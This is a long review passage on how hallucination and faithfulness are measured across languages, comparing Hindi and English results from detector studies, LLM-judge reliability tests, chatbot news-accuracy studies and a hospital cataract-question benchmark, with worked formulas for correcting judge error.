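Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* that training detectors in the language they are tested in recovers most of the performance they lose outside English. They trained detectors on the internal activity of four models as the models named the capitals of places. The score was the chance that a detector rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so guessing gives 50%. Detectors trained and tested in English scored 80% on average. In Hindi, detectors trained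 on English scored about 54% and those trained on Hindi scored 70%. Adding the other languages to the training data made little difference, with a score of 68%.

### The same facts in every language

Datta and colleagues also measured how often the models were right, and their results differ sharply from those of the 30-language study. The models answered the same questions in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, without any passages. In relative terms, average accuracy on three sets of simple factual questions was 49% to 58% lower in Hindi than in English, and 9% to 35% lower in German. Llama 70B named 86% of the capitals correctly in English but only about 44% in Hindi.

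The scoring explains little of this. An answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer. This rule penalises unusual Hindi spellings, but in manual checks it was right over 88% of the time for languages other than English.

The choice of questions probably matters more. Datta and colleagues translated English questions, including one about the capital of Irion County, Texas, which few Hindi texts are likely to mention. The 30-language study took its questions from each language's Wikipedia, so its Hindi questions were about subjects already covered in Hindi. A model answering from memory should do better on those. Both results can therefore be right, because models may answer far fewer questions about American facts correctly in Hindi, yet make errors at an ordinary rate on subjects that Hindi speakers write about.

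### Biographies and conversations

The reference text can also create a gap. FActScore, a method from 2023, splits an English biography into short statements, has a model check each one against Wikipedia, and reports the percentage that are supported. Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024), in *Multilingual hallucination gaps*, extended it to 19 languages. Six models wrote biographies of 485 well-known people from memory, and Mistral 7B checked the statements, either against Wikipedia in the same language or, after translation, against the English edition:

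| Language group | Checked against own-language Wikipedia | Checked against English Wikipedia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 70.3 | 71.8 |
| High-resource, including Spanish and French | 58.5 | 69.3 |
| Medium-resource, including Hindi | 47.8 | 61.3 |
| Low-resource | 44.4 | 47.6 |

Checking against English Wikipedia cuts the gap between English and the medium-resource group from 22.5 points to 10.5, and nearly eliminates the gap for the high-resource group. The two columns use the same biographies, which means much of the apparent gap came from less detailed Wikipedia pages in other languages or from Mistral's weaker grasp of those languages. The remaining gap may partly reflect the choice of people, many of whom are American.

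The medium-resource label for Hindi is again a matter of choice, because other papers classify the language differently. *SHROOM-CAP* (Sinha, Gamba and colleagues, 2025), a contest for detecting hallucinations in scientific text, classes Hindi as high-resource, alongside English, French, Italian and Spanish. *Investigating Hallucination in Conversations for Low Resource Languages* (Das, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) calls it low-resource, and its title applies the same label to Mandarin.

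Das and colleagues had six models continue everyday conversations that GPT-3.5 had translated from English into Hindi, Farsi and Mandarin. They conclude that models hallucinate far more in Hindi and Farsi than in Mandarin, but their two measures of consistency give different results. On one set of conversations, the entailment score, which measures whether one text follows from another, ranged from 29 to 42 in Hindi and from 81 to 95 in Mandarin, while the FactCC score was at least 89 for every model in all three languages. On the other set, GPT-3.5 had a higher entailment score in Hindi (55) than in Mandarin (27).

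Many of the study's examples are failures of relevance. For instance, GPT-3.5 was asked in Hindi how old someone's children were and replied that it would be happy to help answer the question. That reply is useless but contains no invented facts. The study used no passages and made no comparison with English, so it provides little evidence about whether grounded answers in Hindi are faithful.

### Fact-checking from supplied evidence

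Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, tested whether two small models could judge claims from evidence. The evidence was a professional fact-checker's article, from which a model had removed the sentences that gave away the verdict. There were 190 claims per language, and the claims differed between languages. The table shows the percentage of verdicts scored as correct:

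| Model | English | German | Greek | Romanian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.0 | 70.5 | 24.7 | 17.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4 | 63.7 | 46.8 | 34.2 |

Qwen did better in German than in English, although Shah writes that English was best for both models. Both did much worse in Greek and Romanian. Machine-translating the Greek claims into English raised Llama's score from 24.7% to 64.2% and Qwen's from 46.8% to 51.1%.

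These scores mostly measure how often a model answered "refuted", since only that verdict counted as correct. The German scores are especially hard to interpret because they correspond to 134 and 121 of the 190 claims, yet only 109 German claims were labelled "refuted". Unless Shah scored German differently, some of the German verdicts counted as correct must have contradicted the dataset's labels.

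Accuracy also differs from faithfulness when the evidence is false. After Shah altered details in the most relevant sentences, Llama's English score fell from 80% to as low as 17%. Shah treats this drop as a failure, which it is for a fact-checker, but it could also be a sign of faithfulness, because a model that follows its evidence should change its verdict when the evidence changes.

### Which differences could explain the conflict

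The table compares these designs with MEMERAG, the human-labelled study in which Hindi came first:

| Study | Context supplied? | Unit | Source of labels | Languages | English first? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MEMERAG | Yes | Sentence | Native speakers | English, German, Spanish, French, Hindi | No, fourth |
| ul Islam and colleagues | No | Token | Trained detector, corrected | 30, without English | Not tested |
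| Thoresen and Smart | Yes | Token and answer | Trained detectors, uncorrected | English, German, Danish, Icelandic | Yes |
| Datta and colleagues | No | Answer | Match with a reference answer | English, German, Hindi, Bengali, Urdu | Yes |
| Chataigner and colleagues | No | Single fact | Mistral 7B with Wikipedia | 19, including English, Spanish, French, Hindi | Yes, against the group averages |
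| Das and colleagues | No | Reply | Two automatic scores | Hindi, Farsi, Mandarin | Not tested |
| Shah | Yes | Verdict | Fact-checkers' verdicts | English, German, Greek, Romanian | For one of two models |

English came first both with and without a context, so the presence of a context can't explain the conflict by itself. Thoresen and Smart got the same order by token and by answer, so the unit doesn't explain it either. The 30-language study left English out, so it couldn't have found an English lead. It may also have missed a link with a language's resources because of its questions, its correction or vague answers in some languages.

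MEMERAG is harder to reconcile with MultiWikiQHalluA. Both gave models the source text and compared English with German, but German did better in MEMERAG and English did better in MultiWikiQHalluA. MEMERAG's answers were one or more full sentences long, and most of the errors that put English behind were faulty reasoning and shifted nuances. MultiWikiQHalluA's questions gave models little chance to make such errors because the answers appear word for word in the article, and its detectors, which were trained on wrong names, dates and numbers, may not notice them. If this explains the difference, models are better at copying a fact in English than in German, but no better at drawing conclusions from a passage. Running Thoresen and Smart's English and German detectors on MEMERAG's labelled answers would show which errors they miss.

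The effect of supplying the article also remains untested. Testing it would mean running the same models on the same questions, with and without the article, and checking the answers with the same detector. Thoresen and Smart have released detectors for 30 European languages, which would make this fairly easy in English and German. Hindi would need a new detector, and native speakers would have to check its false alarms before anyone compared the Hindi rate with the English one.

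## How reliably automated judges work in each language

If an LLM judge makes more mistakes in one language than in another, it can create a false gap in faithfulness between them or hide a real one. On MEMERAG's human-labelled sentences, judges are usually a little more accurate in Hindi than in English, probably because the English answers take more inference to check. When the content is the same in every language, judges do worse in Hindi than in English, though the strongest judge loses only about a point. Even that judge has a balanced accuracy of only about 73% on MEMERAG, so its raw scores are a poor basis for comparing languages.

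### How a judge's mistakes change the measured rate

Let p be the true share of supported sentences, s the share of supported sentences that the judge accepts, and t the share of unsupported sentences that it rejects. The judge accepts some sentences correctly and others by mistake, and the two add up to:

measured rate = p × s + (1 − p) × (1 − t)

Suppose that 70% of sentences are supported in each of two languages and that the judge accepts 90% of the supported sentences in both. It rejects 60% of unsupported sentences in the first language but only 40% in the second. The measured share of supported sentences is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 75% in the first language and 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 81% in the second. Answers in the second language look six points more faithful only because the judge misses more of their errors.

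The same judge can also hide a real difference. If only half of the sentences in the second language were supported, the measured rate would be 75% in both languages, even though the true rates differed by 20 points.

Cruz Blandón and colleagues report mistakes on this scale for two judges on the French answers in MEMERAG. GPT-4o mini accepted 87% of the supported sentences and rejected 60% of the unsupported ones. Llama 3.2 90B accepted 93% and rejected only 34%. Annotators found support for 62% of the French sentences, excluding one that was too hard to judge. With these rates, the formula gives the share of sentences each judge would accept as 69% for GPT-4o mini and 83% for Llama. This 14-point gap between judges is larger than most of the differences between languages in MEMERAG.

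If s and t are known, we can solve the formula for the true rate:

p = (measured rate − (1 − t)) / (s + t − 1)

For the second language in the first example, this gives (0.81 − 0.6) / 0.3 = 70%, the correct value. The correction is the same as the one based on false-alarm rates for trained detectors.

The divisor, s + t − 1, equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. It is zero for a judge that guesses at random, so no correction is possible. If s and t are the same in two languages, the measured gap between the languages is the true gap multiplied by s + t − 1. At a balanced accuracy of 75%, a true gap of 10 points is therefore measured as 5.

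The correction requires s and t separately, so balanced accuracy alone isn't enough. A judge with s at 90% and t at 60% has the same balanced accuracy as one with s at 60% and t at 90%. With a true rate of 70%, the first gives a measured rate of 75% and the second gives 45%. Papers that test judges in several languages mostly publish balanced accuracy, which readers can't use on its own to correct results.

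### Judges tested on MEMERAG's human labels

Cruz Blandón and colleagues tested four judges with four prompts. The plain prompt asked only whether the passages supported the answer. The others added step-by-step reasoning, a version of the annotators' guidelines, or both. The guidelines list what counts as unsupported, such as a conclusion that doesn't follow or a change in how certain something is. The table shows balanced accuracy averaged over the five languages:

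| Judge | Plain | Reasoning | Guidelines | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 59.7 | 61.4 | 71.6 | 71.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 66.7 | 68.8 | 72.6 | 71.8 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 58.0 | 59.9 | 62.8 | 64.4 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 55.4 | 62.5 | 57.9 | 61.6 |

The guidelines raised GPT-4o mini's average by 12 points, with gains of 10 points in English, 11 in German, 15 in French and 16 in Spanish, but under 2 in Hindi. GPT-4o mini was 12 points more accurate in Hindi than in English with the plain prompt, but only 4 points more accurate with the guidelines. Much of the apparent effect of language therefore came from a prompt that didn't explain what "supported" meant.

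The guidelines prompt mixes relevance into a test of faithfulness by requiring the judge to reject an answer that doesn't address the question. The prompt as printed also doesn't include the question.

In November 2026, Liu and colleagues tested three newer judges on the same labels: GPT-6.1, Qwen3.8-27B and Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that outputs a probability for each possible judgement instead of writing text. The next table compares their balanced accuracy with the average of the four 2025 judges when given both the guidelines and the reasoning step. The second column, calculated from MEMERAG's labels, shows how many sentences were logical conclusions, wrong reasoning or shifts of nuance.

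| Language | Inference or nuance (% of sentences) | 2025 judges | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B | GPT-6.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 58.0 | 63.4 | 67.3 | 70.8 | 72.1 |
| Spanish | 36.1 | 65.8 | 68.9 | 76.6 | 73.3 |
| French | 35.5 | 69.1 | 70.3 | 76.0 | 73.9 |
| German | 29.4 | 68.4 | 66.7 | 72.5 | 73.1 |
| Hindi | 7.7 | 72.4 | 71.9 | 74.6 | 75.1 |

All three newer judges did better in Hindi than in English. GPT-6.1's 3-point difference could easily be chance, since the standard errors for single judges in 2025 were between 2 and 3 points in each language. The 9-point difference in the 2025 average is too large to be chance. But all the judges labelled the same sentences, so seven judges that agree are not independent pieces of evidence.

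The second column may explain why English is hardest. It counts wrong reasoning, shifted nuances and correct logical conclusions, the three groups on which Cruz Blandón and colleagues found that judges disagreed with the annotators most often. In French, for example, GPT-4o mini accepted 93% of direct paraphrases but only 80% of logical conclusions, and it caught 27% of shifted nuances.

The explanation has two weak points. German judgements were less accurate than the share of inference would predict, and some of the many Hindi sentences labelled "other" may have been inferences. Anyone could test the explanation by using the released labels to compare the judges' accuracy on direct paraphrases alone. If the difference between English and Hindi disappears, the judges handle both languages equally well and the English sentences are harder to judge.

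GPT-6.1 averaged 73.5%, only about 2 points above GPT-4o mini with the guidelines, even though it is a much stronger model. The set-up may be partly responsible, since Liu and colleagues set GPT-6.1 to low reasoning effort, asked for one-word replies, and combined a question about support with a separate question about relevance. Sheth and colleagues used their own prompts and no special method, and got between 70% and 81% from five open models on the four other languages. The labels may also partly limit the scores, since careful annotators sometimes disagree.

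### Tests in which judges do worse in Hindi

The parallel questions of Global-MMLU-Lite separate the effect of language from the effect of harder sentences. Liu and colleagues asked the judges whether a proposed answer to each of 311 exam questions was correct, once with the right answer and once with a wrong one. Balanced accuracy was:

| Judge | English | German | Spanish | French | Hindi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
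| Jev | 93.6 | 92.8 | 93.9 | 92.6 | 88.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.9 | 87.8 | 87.3 | 87.5 | 77.8 |
| GPT-6.1 | 97.3 | 96.1 | 96.6 | 96.1 | 96.1 |

Qwen scored 12 points lower in Hindi than in English, and Jev scored 5 points lower. GPT-6.1 lost only 1.2 points, or seven or eight judgements out of 622, and did as well in Hindi as in German and French. These results are the best evidence that Hindi itself makes judging harder for some models. However, the test includes no passages and the judge has to know the answer, so it doesn't test faithfulness. A model that knows fewer facts when asked in Hindi could still compare a Hindi sentence with a Hindi passage well.

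Jev and Qwen also erred in opposite directions. In the seven low-resource languages, which don't include Hindi, Jev's new mistakes were mostly wrong answers that it had rejected in English but accepted in these languages. These made up 8.25% of all judgements, or about one in six wrong answers, since half of the proposed answers were wrong. GPT-6.1 made this mistake on about one wrong answer in fifty. Qwen's new mistakes were mostly correct answers that it rejected. A study that used Jev as its judge would therefore tend to overrate answers in low-resource languages, and one that used Qwen would tend to underrate them.

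Judging summaries is closer to judging grounded answers, because the judge compares a text with its source. METAL contains summaries in ten languages, and three people labelled each summary. When Liu and colleagues asked the three automated judges to detect unsupported content in them, all had their lowest balanced accuracy in Hindi. GPT-6.1 scored 71.7% in Hindi and 76.9% in English, while Qwen scored 74.8% and 75.2%.

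With fewer than 100 summaries per language, even a gap of 12 points between two languages could be due to chance. All three judges did better in Swahili, at 81% to 90%, than in English, so a shortage of training text doesn't explain the ranking.

The difference between languages was larger when the judges rated METAL summaries on three-level scales for language, writing quality and coverage of the main points. GPT-6.1's agreement with the annotators, on a measure that gives each level equal weight, was 64.9 in English and 37.6 in Hindi. Agreement was again relatively high in Swahili, at 58.0. The Hindi annotators may have used the scales differently, which would lower any judge's agreement with them. Coverage of the main points is the closest measure here to relevance. None of these papers reports a judge's accuracy on MEMERAG's relevance labels alone.

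Sheth and colleagues found a similar pattern in mFACE, a set of news summaries from the BBC's regional editions with human labels for faithfulness. Their best method reached a balanced accuracy of 85.5% in Spanish and 82.4% in French but only 70.0% in Hindi. On MEMERAG, the same method scored higher in Hindi (82.2%) than in Spanish, so a judge's accuracy on one kind of Hindi text does not reliably predict its accuracy on another.

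### Higher scores for languages with less text

Many judges give a score instead of a yes or no, and developers accept every answer above some threshold. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave judges the same questions and responses in 23 languages, using professional translations. The judges were four prompted models, which scored each response from 1 to 5, and four reward models, which developers use to score responses during training.

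The prompted models gave Hindi the highest average score, 3.71, compared with 3.25 for German and English, 3.24 for Spanish and 3.23 for French. The reward models gave English the lowest average of the 23 languages and Hindi the fourth highest. They tended to give higher scores to languages with a smaller share of Common Crawl (rank correlation −0.81).

The researchers then accepted every response that scored above the overall median. For the reward models, the share of accepted responses differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages, even though the responses were the same. The usual check on such models, whether they prefer the better of two responses, doesn't reveal this problem, because the better of two Hindi responses still comes first if both get half a point too much.

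Two newer judges showed the same tendency, with gaps in acceptance of 14 to 20 points for GPT-4.1 mini and 30 to 33 points for Qwen3-32B. In all four tests, Hindi was among the three most generously scored languages, and English was among the three most strictly scored.

Zhou and colleagues suspect that models give higher scores when they are less certain about a text. Languages that were less predictable to the reward models got higher scores on average. But within a single language, less predictable responses got higher scores on some tasks and lower scores on others, so uncertainty can't be the whole explanation. The prompted judges also received their instructions in the language of the response, which may have affected their scores, but this can't explain the result for the reward models because they received no instructions.

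The judges in these experiments scored general answers to chat, reasoning and code requests without checking them against passages, so it is an inference that a judge would also be more generous about faithfulness in Hindi. The inference is more plausible because the judges scored the worse response from each pair. The extra points therefore went to flawed answers, much as a lenient faithfulness judge would accept unsupported sentences.

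If this leniency extends to faithfulness, studies that rely on LLM judges have probably understated how much faithfulness drops in languages with less text. Judge leniency can't explain Hindi's lead in MEMERAG, because people labeled that dataset.

### Do judges agree with themselves across languages?

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested five models from 2024 or earlier on five tasks in 25 languages. They measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, on which 1 means a judge gives the same verdict in every language and 0 means no more agreement than chance. They report an average of about 0.3, although the yes-or-no results in their main table average 0.24. Consistency with English was much lower for languages such as Telugu than for European languages. Neither larger models nor a model trained specifically for multilingual use did reliably better.

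In the November 2026 tests on Global-MMLU-Lite, GPT-6.1 had a kappa of 0.95, Jev 0.81 and Qwen 0.63. These are far higher than Fu and Liu's kappas, but much of the gap comes from how the tests were designed. Fu and Liu gave the judges only correct answers, so nearly every verdict should have been "correct". When one verdict is that common, chance agreement is very high, and a few mistakes push kappa close to zero.

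For example, GPT-3.5 was right 97.7% of the time on a reading comprehension test but had a kappa of only 0.14. Those two figures imply that its verdicts in any two languages agreed about 96% of the time. The same calculation gives about 91% for GPT-4o on that test and 80% on maths questions. These rates are still too low for measuring a gap of a few points between languages, but they are much better than a kappa of 0.3 suggests. Because the study used only correct answers, it measured wrongful rejections and couldn't detect leniency.

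Fu and Liu tried two remedies. Asking GPT-4o to explain its grades raised kappa on reading comprehension from 0.25 to 0.32 with general instructions, but only from 0.21 to 0.22 with detailed ones. They also took a majority vote of three open models. The vote was usually more consistent than the worst of the three, but on yes-or-no judgements it beat the best one on only two of the five tasks. Voting therefore mainly protects against picking a bad judge.

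### Training on English labels

Sheth and colleagues propose a way to use human labels in English to improve judgements in other languages. It works as follows:

1. A model proposes a handful of broad criteria for faithfulness, such as factual accuracy and whether the answer is as specific as the evidence, and writes several questions for each.
2. The judge scores each answer on every question from 1 to 10, and the scores are averaged by criterion.
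3. A very small neural network learns from English human labels how to turn these averages into "supported" or "not supported".
4. The researchers apply the trained network to other languages without any labels in those languages.

The table shows balanced accuracy on MEMERAG, averaged over German, French, Spanish and Hindi. Except in the bottom row, the averages are calculated from the published scores for each language.

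| Judge | Plain prompt | Best alternative | Shared criteria |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 70B | 70.5 | 76.7 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.6 | 76.1 | 80.4 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 78.6 | 78.8 | 81.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 80.9 | 81.2 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 76.7 | 78.1 | 81.6 |

The paper's main result is a gain of 3.5 points for Qwen3-235B. Llama 70B and Qwen3-32B gained more, while gpt-oss-120B, which was already at 81% with a plain prompt, gained almost nothing. All five judges ended up between 80% and 82%, which may be close to the highest possible agreement with these labels.

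The labels seem to matter more than the criteria. When Qwen3-235B combined the criteria scores itself, without any training on labels, it reached only 77.2%, slightly less than with the annotators' guidelines. The method also needs few labels. Accuracy levelled off after 20% to 30% of the English training data, or roughly 55 to 80 sentences if the researchers used all of MEMERAG's English labels. A team that already has English labels can therefore improve a mediocre judge with little extra work. But a network trained only on English can't learn that a judge is more lenient in Hindi.

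### Instructions in English or in the local language

Translating a judge's instructions seems to make little difference to its accuracy. Liu and colleagues tested the judge Jev on the same material with instructions in English and in the language of the content. On Global-MMLU-Lite, its balanced accuracy was 89.4% with English instructions and 89.2% with translated ones. When it chose between two responses in eight languages, including German and Hindi, it matched human preferences 67.4% of the time with English instructions and 67.0% with translated ones. Neither difference was significant, and the translated instructions used 14% to 39% more input tokens.

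English instructions are therefore a sensible default, though the test covered only one unusual model and didn't include faithfulness. In the OneRuler experiments, Korean instructions lowered models' scores by up to 20 points when they searched a long book, which is a reason to check other judges before assuming the same of them.

### Human labels in each language

Researchers rarely validate judges in every language they use them for. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a review of the field, searched the titles and abstracts in a large archive of language-technology research and found 650 papers on LLM judges. Only 33 used the judges in multilingual or low-resource settings, and two of those dealt with retrieval-augmented generation. At least 18 of the 33 compared the judge with human or reference labels in one or more languages. However, a paper could be included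 in that count after checking the judge only in English, which wouldn't show whether the judge was too lenient in Hindi. The review also found that many studies relied on a single judge and trusted its verdicts too readily.

Zhou and colleagues used one simple correction, subtracting the difference between a language's average score and the overall average from every score in that language. This reduced the average gap in acceptance between the most and least favoured languages from 33.4 points to 11.6. Some of the gap remained because scores were more spread out in some languages than in others, and because some responses gained more than others from a change of language.

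This correction works only because the responses were the same in every language. If a team applied it to answers to its own users' questions, it would remove real differences in quality along with the judge's bias. The adjustment has to be estimated from parallel content or human labels.

Human labels can also improve the threshold for counting a sentence as supported. On MEMERAG, Jev gave a supported sentence a higher probability than an unsupported one 81% of the time, compared with 82% for Qwen, yet Jev's balanced accuracy was 5 points lower than Qwen's. Jev therefore ranks sentences about as well as Qwen, but 50% is a poor threshold for it. Choosing a threshold with a few dozen labelled sentences per language would probably remove much of the difference in accuracy.

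Keeping only the verdicts that a judge is confident about is riskier. It raised Jev's accuracy on Global-MMLU-Lite from 90% to 99% but discarded 72% of the judgements. If a judge is less confident in Hindi than in another language, more Hindi sentences drop out, and the remaining sentences in the two languages are no longer comparable. Sending the uncertain cases to people avoids this problem.

The most reliable way to measure a rate is to have native speakers label a random sample of the system's own answers in each language. The team then calculates what share of the sentences the judge accepted are actually supported, and what share of those it rejected are, and weights the two shares by how often the judge accepts and rejects sentences in the full set. For example, if 70% of sentences are supported, and the judge accepts 90% of supported sentences and rejects 60% of unsupported ones,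 it accepts 75% of all sentences, of which 84% are supported, and rejects 25%, of which 28% are supported. The estimate is 0.75 × 0.84 + 0.25 × 0.28 = 70%.

With 300 labelled sentences and a very large number of judged ones, this estimate has a margin of error of about 4.4 points, if we treat sentences as independent. The 300 labels alone would give 5.2 points. Adding a judge of this quality therefore reduces the margin as much as labelling about 40% more sentences, while adding one with s at 95% and t at 85% would reduce it as much as almost tripling the number of labels. Estimating s and t from the same 300 sentences and solving the earlier formula gives a margin of 8.3 points, which is worse than ignoring the judge. That formula is more useful when the only available labels come from a different set of answers, and it then assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on both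 sets.

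## Evidence from systems in use and from developers' reports

In early 2026, commercial chatbots with web search were 10 to 12 points less accurate on Hindi news questions than on English or French ones, mostly because they found the wrong web pages or none. Tests of real products like these give a good indication of what users get, but they rarely record the passages the model read, so they can't show how faithful the answers were. A field test of a health chatbot controlled the passages but included only 19 Hindi questions. Developers report scores for Hindi that are very close to those for English, but the scores Anthropic publishes by language measure knowledge rather than grounding.

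### News questions in six languages

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots on 14 consecutive days in February 2026. Each day they collected stories from six BBC services, whose local journalists write in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Gemini 3 Flash then wrote 25 questions per service, each with five possible answers. The questions were about details, such as when and where a Lamborghini crashed in Kanpur.

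Average accuracy was 79.3% in Hindi and between 88.9% and 91.3% in the other five languages, which included English and French. All six chatbots did worst in Hindi, but the oldest, GPT-4o mini, widened the average gap. The published error counts imply that it got about 54% of the Hindi questions right, while the other five chatbots averaged 84% in Hindi and 92% to 95% in the other languages.

Chance probably doesn't explain the gap, because each language had 350 questions. Even if all six chatbots had failed on exactly the same questions, a gap of about 5 points would be statistically significant. But the questions differed between languages. BBC Hindi runs more local, transport and education stories, and the chatbots did worse on these in every language. When Suzgun and colleagues compared stories on the same topic, the gap shrank but didn't disappear.

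The scores also overstate the chatbots' accuracy in every language. On questions from one day in April, accuracy fell from 87% to about 70% when the chatbots had to write an answer instead of choosing one.

### Poor search or poor reading

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether errors come from the search or from how the model reads the pages it finds. Suppose a model answers correctly 97% of the time when it has the right page and 55% of the time when it doesn't, the second figure being roughly the chatbots' accuracy in English without search. If the search finds the right page for 95% of English questions and 70% of Hindi ones, accuracy is 95% in English and 84% in Hindi, close to the real results for the five stronger chatbots. But Hindi accuracy would also be 84% if the search found the right page for 95% of Hindi questions and the model answered correctly from those pages only 86% of the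 time.

Suzgun and colleagues had three language models sort all 1,497 errors by cause. In 38.8% of cases, the chatbot had found nothing useful. In another 32.7%, it had found a page on the right topic with different details. For example, BBC Hindi reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors. The chatbots answered from English pages that put the share at 10% to 12%, so their answers were wrong but faithful to their sources.

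Errors in which a chatbot misused what it had found are closer to failures of faithfulness. They include misreading the page, attaching a fact to the wrong person and overriding the evidence with the model's own beliefs. They made up 19% of the errors, or 2.3% of all answers. The chatbots picked from five options, which gave them little chance to add invented details, so these figures don't measure how often they hallucinate. The classification is also uncertain, because all three models that sorted the errors agreed on only 54.5% of them.

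Other results support poor search as the main cause of the gap in Hindi. Grok 4, the chatbot that cited the BBC most, cited it about eight or nine times a day in each of the other languages but only twice a day in Hindi. Without web search, the chatbots got nearly 60% of the Hindi questions right, about the same share as in English, so the gap appeared only when they had to find and use web pages.

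Suzgun and colleagues suspect that the search favours English sources. English Wikipedia was the most cited site for Hindi questions, ahead of every Hindi news outlet. However, it supplied only 3.1% of the citations, and it was also among the three most cited sites for Arabic, Russian and Turkish, where accuracy was nearly as high as in English. Relying on English pages therefore can't fully explain the Hindi results. Poor indexing of Hindi pages and inconsistent spellings of Hindi names could also contribute. The test setup could contribute too, because all the queries came from servers in the United States, where a search engine may rank English pages higher than it would in India.

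### Journalists' ratings of AI assistants

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants* in 2025. For this study, 271 journalists from 22 broadcasters rated 2,709 answers by the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The broadcasters put the same 30 questions to each assistant in May and June 2025, in 14 languages that included English, German, French and Spanish but not Hindi. They temporarily lifted any technical blocks that kept the assistants from reading their websites.

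The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common kind was sourcing, at 31%, followed by accuracy, at 20%. To rate sourcing, they checked whether the assistant's cited sources supported its claims, which is close to a test of faithfulness. But they also counted a missing set of links as a significant sourcing problem, even if the assistant had followed its sources closely. Gemini had sourcing problems in 72% of its answers. Without Gemini, the overall share of answers with sourcing problems falls from 31% to 18%.

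Quotations are less ambiguous to check, because a quote either matches its source or doesn't. Of the answers that contained direct quotes, 12% had a significant problem with them. In one French answer, Gemini added words to a line from a satirical Radio France programme and presented the joke as news.

None of the ratings measured relevance directly. The closest one measured whether an answer gave enough context for a non-expert, and 14% of answers had significant problems with that. Copilot did worst, at 23%, and the Swedish broadcaster SVT thought this was because its answers were the shortest. Some answers didn't answer the question. For example, when Lithuanian journalists asked how Donald Trump had calculated his tariffs, Copilot didn't explain the calculation.

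EBU and BBC report that the share of answers with a significant problem ranged from 26% to 67% across 23 sets of about 120 answers, one for each combination of broadcaster and language. If every set had the same true rate, chance would typically produce a range of 17 or 18 percentage points rather than 41, so the sets probably do differ. Language may not be the reason, however, as EBU and BBC give no results by language and warn that they didn't design the study to compare languages.

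Two of the English sets show that factors other than language can greatly affect the results. The BBC, whose set included answers to some questions of its own, found significant problems in 37% of answers. The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, which also tested in English, found "notable flaws" in 53%, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. If both broadcasters counted the same thing, the 16-point difference is larger than chance would usually produce. The two newsrooms may have judged differently, or the assistants may have handled one website better than the other. The requests also differed, because each broadcaster told the assistants to use its own reporting where possible.

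EBU and BBC compare languages only on links, which they could count automatically. Answers in English were significantly more likely to contain at least one link. The Georgian broadcaster GPB also complained that most answers relied on English summaries even when the prompt specified GPB's own site, much as the chatbots did with some of the Hindi questions.

These results are old for products that change so quickly. The BBC's own rate of significant problems had already fallen from 51% to 37% since its previous round of tests, published in February 2025. No repeat of the international study seems to have appeared, and Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 2025 figures in July 2026.

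### Hindi questions from cataract patients

*HEALTH-PARIKSHA* (Gumma, Raghunath and Sitaram, 2024) used questions that patients and their families had sent over WhatsApp to a chatbot at an Indian hospital. The patients were about to have cataract surgery, and they could type or speak in English, Hindi, Kannada, Tamil or Telugu. The chatbot translated each question into English if necessary, searched the hospital's documents, and had GPT-4 draft an answer for a doctor to check.

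Gumma and colleagues then gave 24 models the patients' questions along with the same three document passages that GPT-4 had received. Because the passages were fixed for each question, differences in search couldn't favour one model over another. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 2 against the version that the doctor had approved. The table shows the average scores for factual correctness of the nine models that their developers hadn't specially adapted to Indian languages:

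| Model | English | Hindi |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.62 | 1.21 |
| GPT-4 | 1.56 | 1.26 |
| Phi-3.5 MoE | 1.43 | 0.79 |
| Mistral Large | 1.42 | 1.26 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 1.07 | 1.05 |
| Aya 23 35B | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| GPT-4o | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Command R+ | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.77 | 0.53 |

The 19 models that answered in both languages averaged 1.04 in English and 0.72 in Hindi. Special training for Indian languages didn't reliably help, and several adapted models did worse in Hindi than Gemma or Aya.

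This apparently large gap rests on only 19 Hindi questions, compared with 666 in English, out of 749 in total. If scores typically vary by 0.8 points from question to question, the average of 19 scores has a margin of error of almost 0.4 points. Testing more models doesn't solve this, because they all answered the same 19 questions. Gumma and colleagues caution against treating the non-English results as definitive.

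The gap between English and Hindi doesn't seem to come from the judge, GPT-4o. Native speakers also rated how closely five models' answers matched the approved ones in meaning, using all the Hindi questions and 100 of the English ones. Their ratings averaged 1.00 in English and 0.79 in Hindi. GPT-4o's averages were lower, at 0.85 and 0.70, and the gap between them was slightly smaller.

Gumma and colleagues kept only the questions for which a doctor had approved GPT-4's draft without changes. This makes the test less like real use, because it removes the questions that the original system got wrong. It also favours GPT-4, because its drafts became the reference answers. The test also left out a translation step that the original system used to help patients who wrote in Hindi.

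### Mixed language and Latin script

Many of the patients' questions don't clearly belong to one language. One person wrote in Latin letters, "Agar operation ke baad pain ho raha hai, to kya karna hai?" ("If there is pain after the surgery, what should I do?"). Gumma and colleagues classified such questions by the language of their grammar, so an English question with one Hindi word counted as English.

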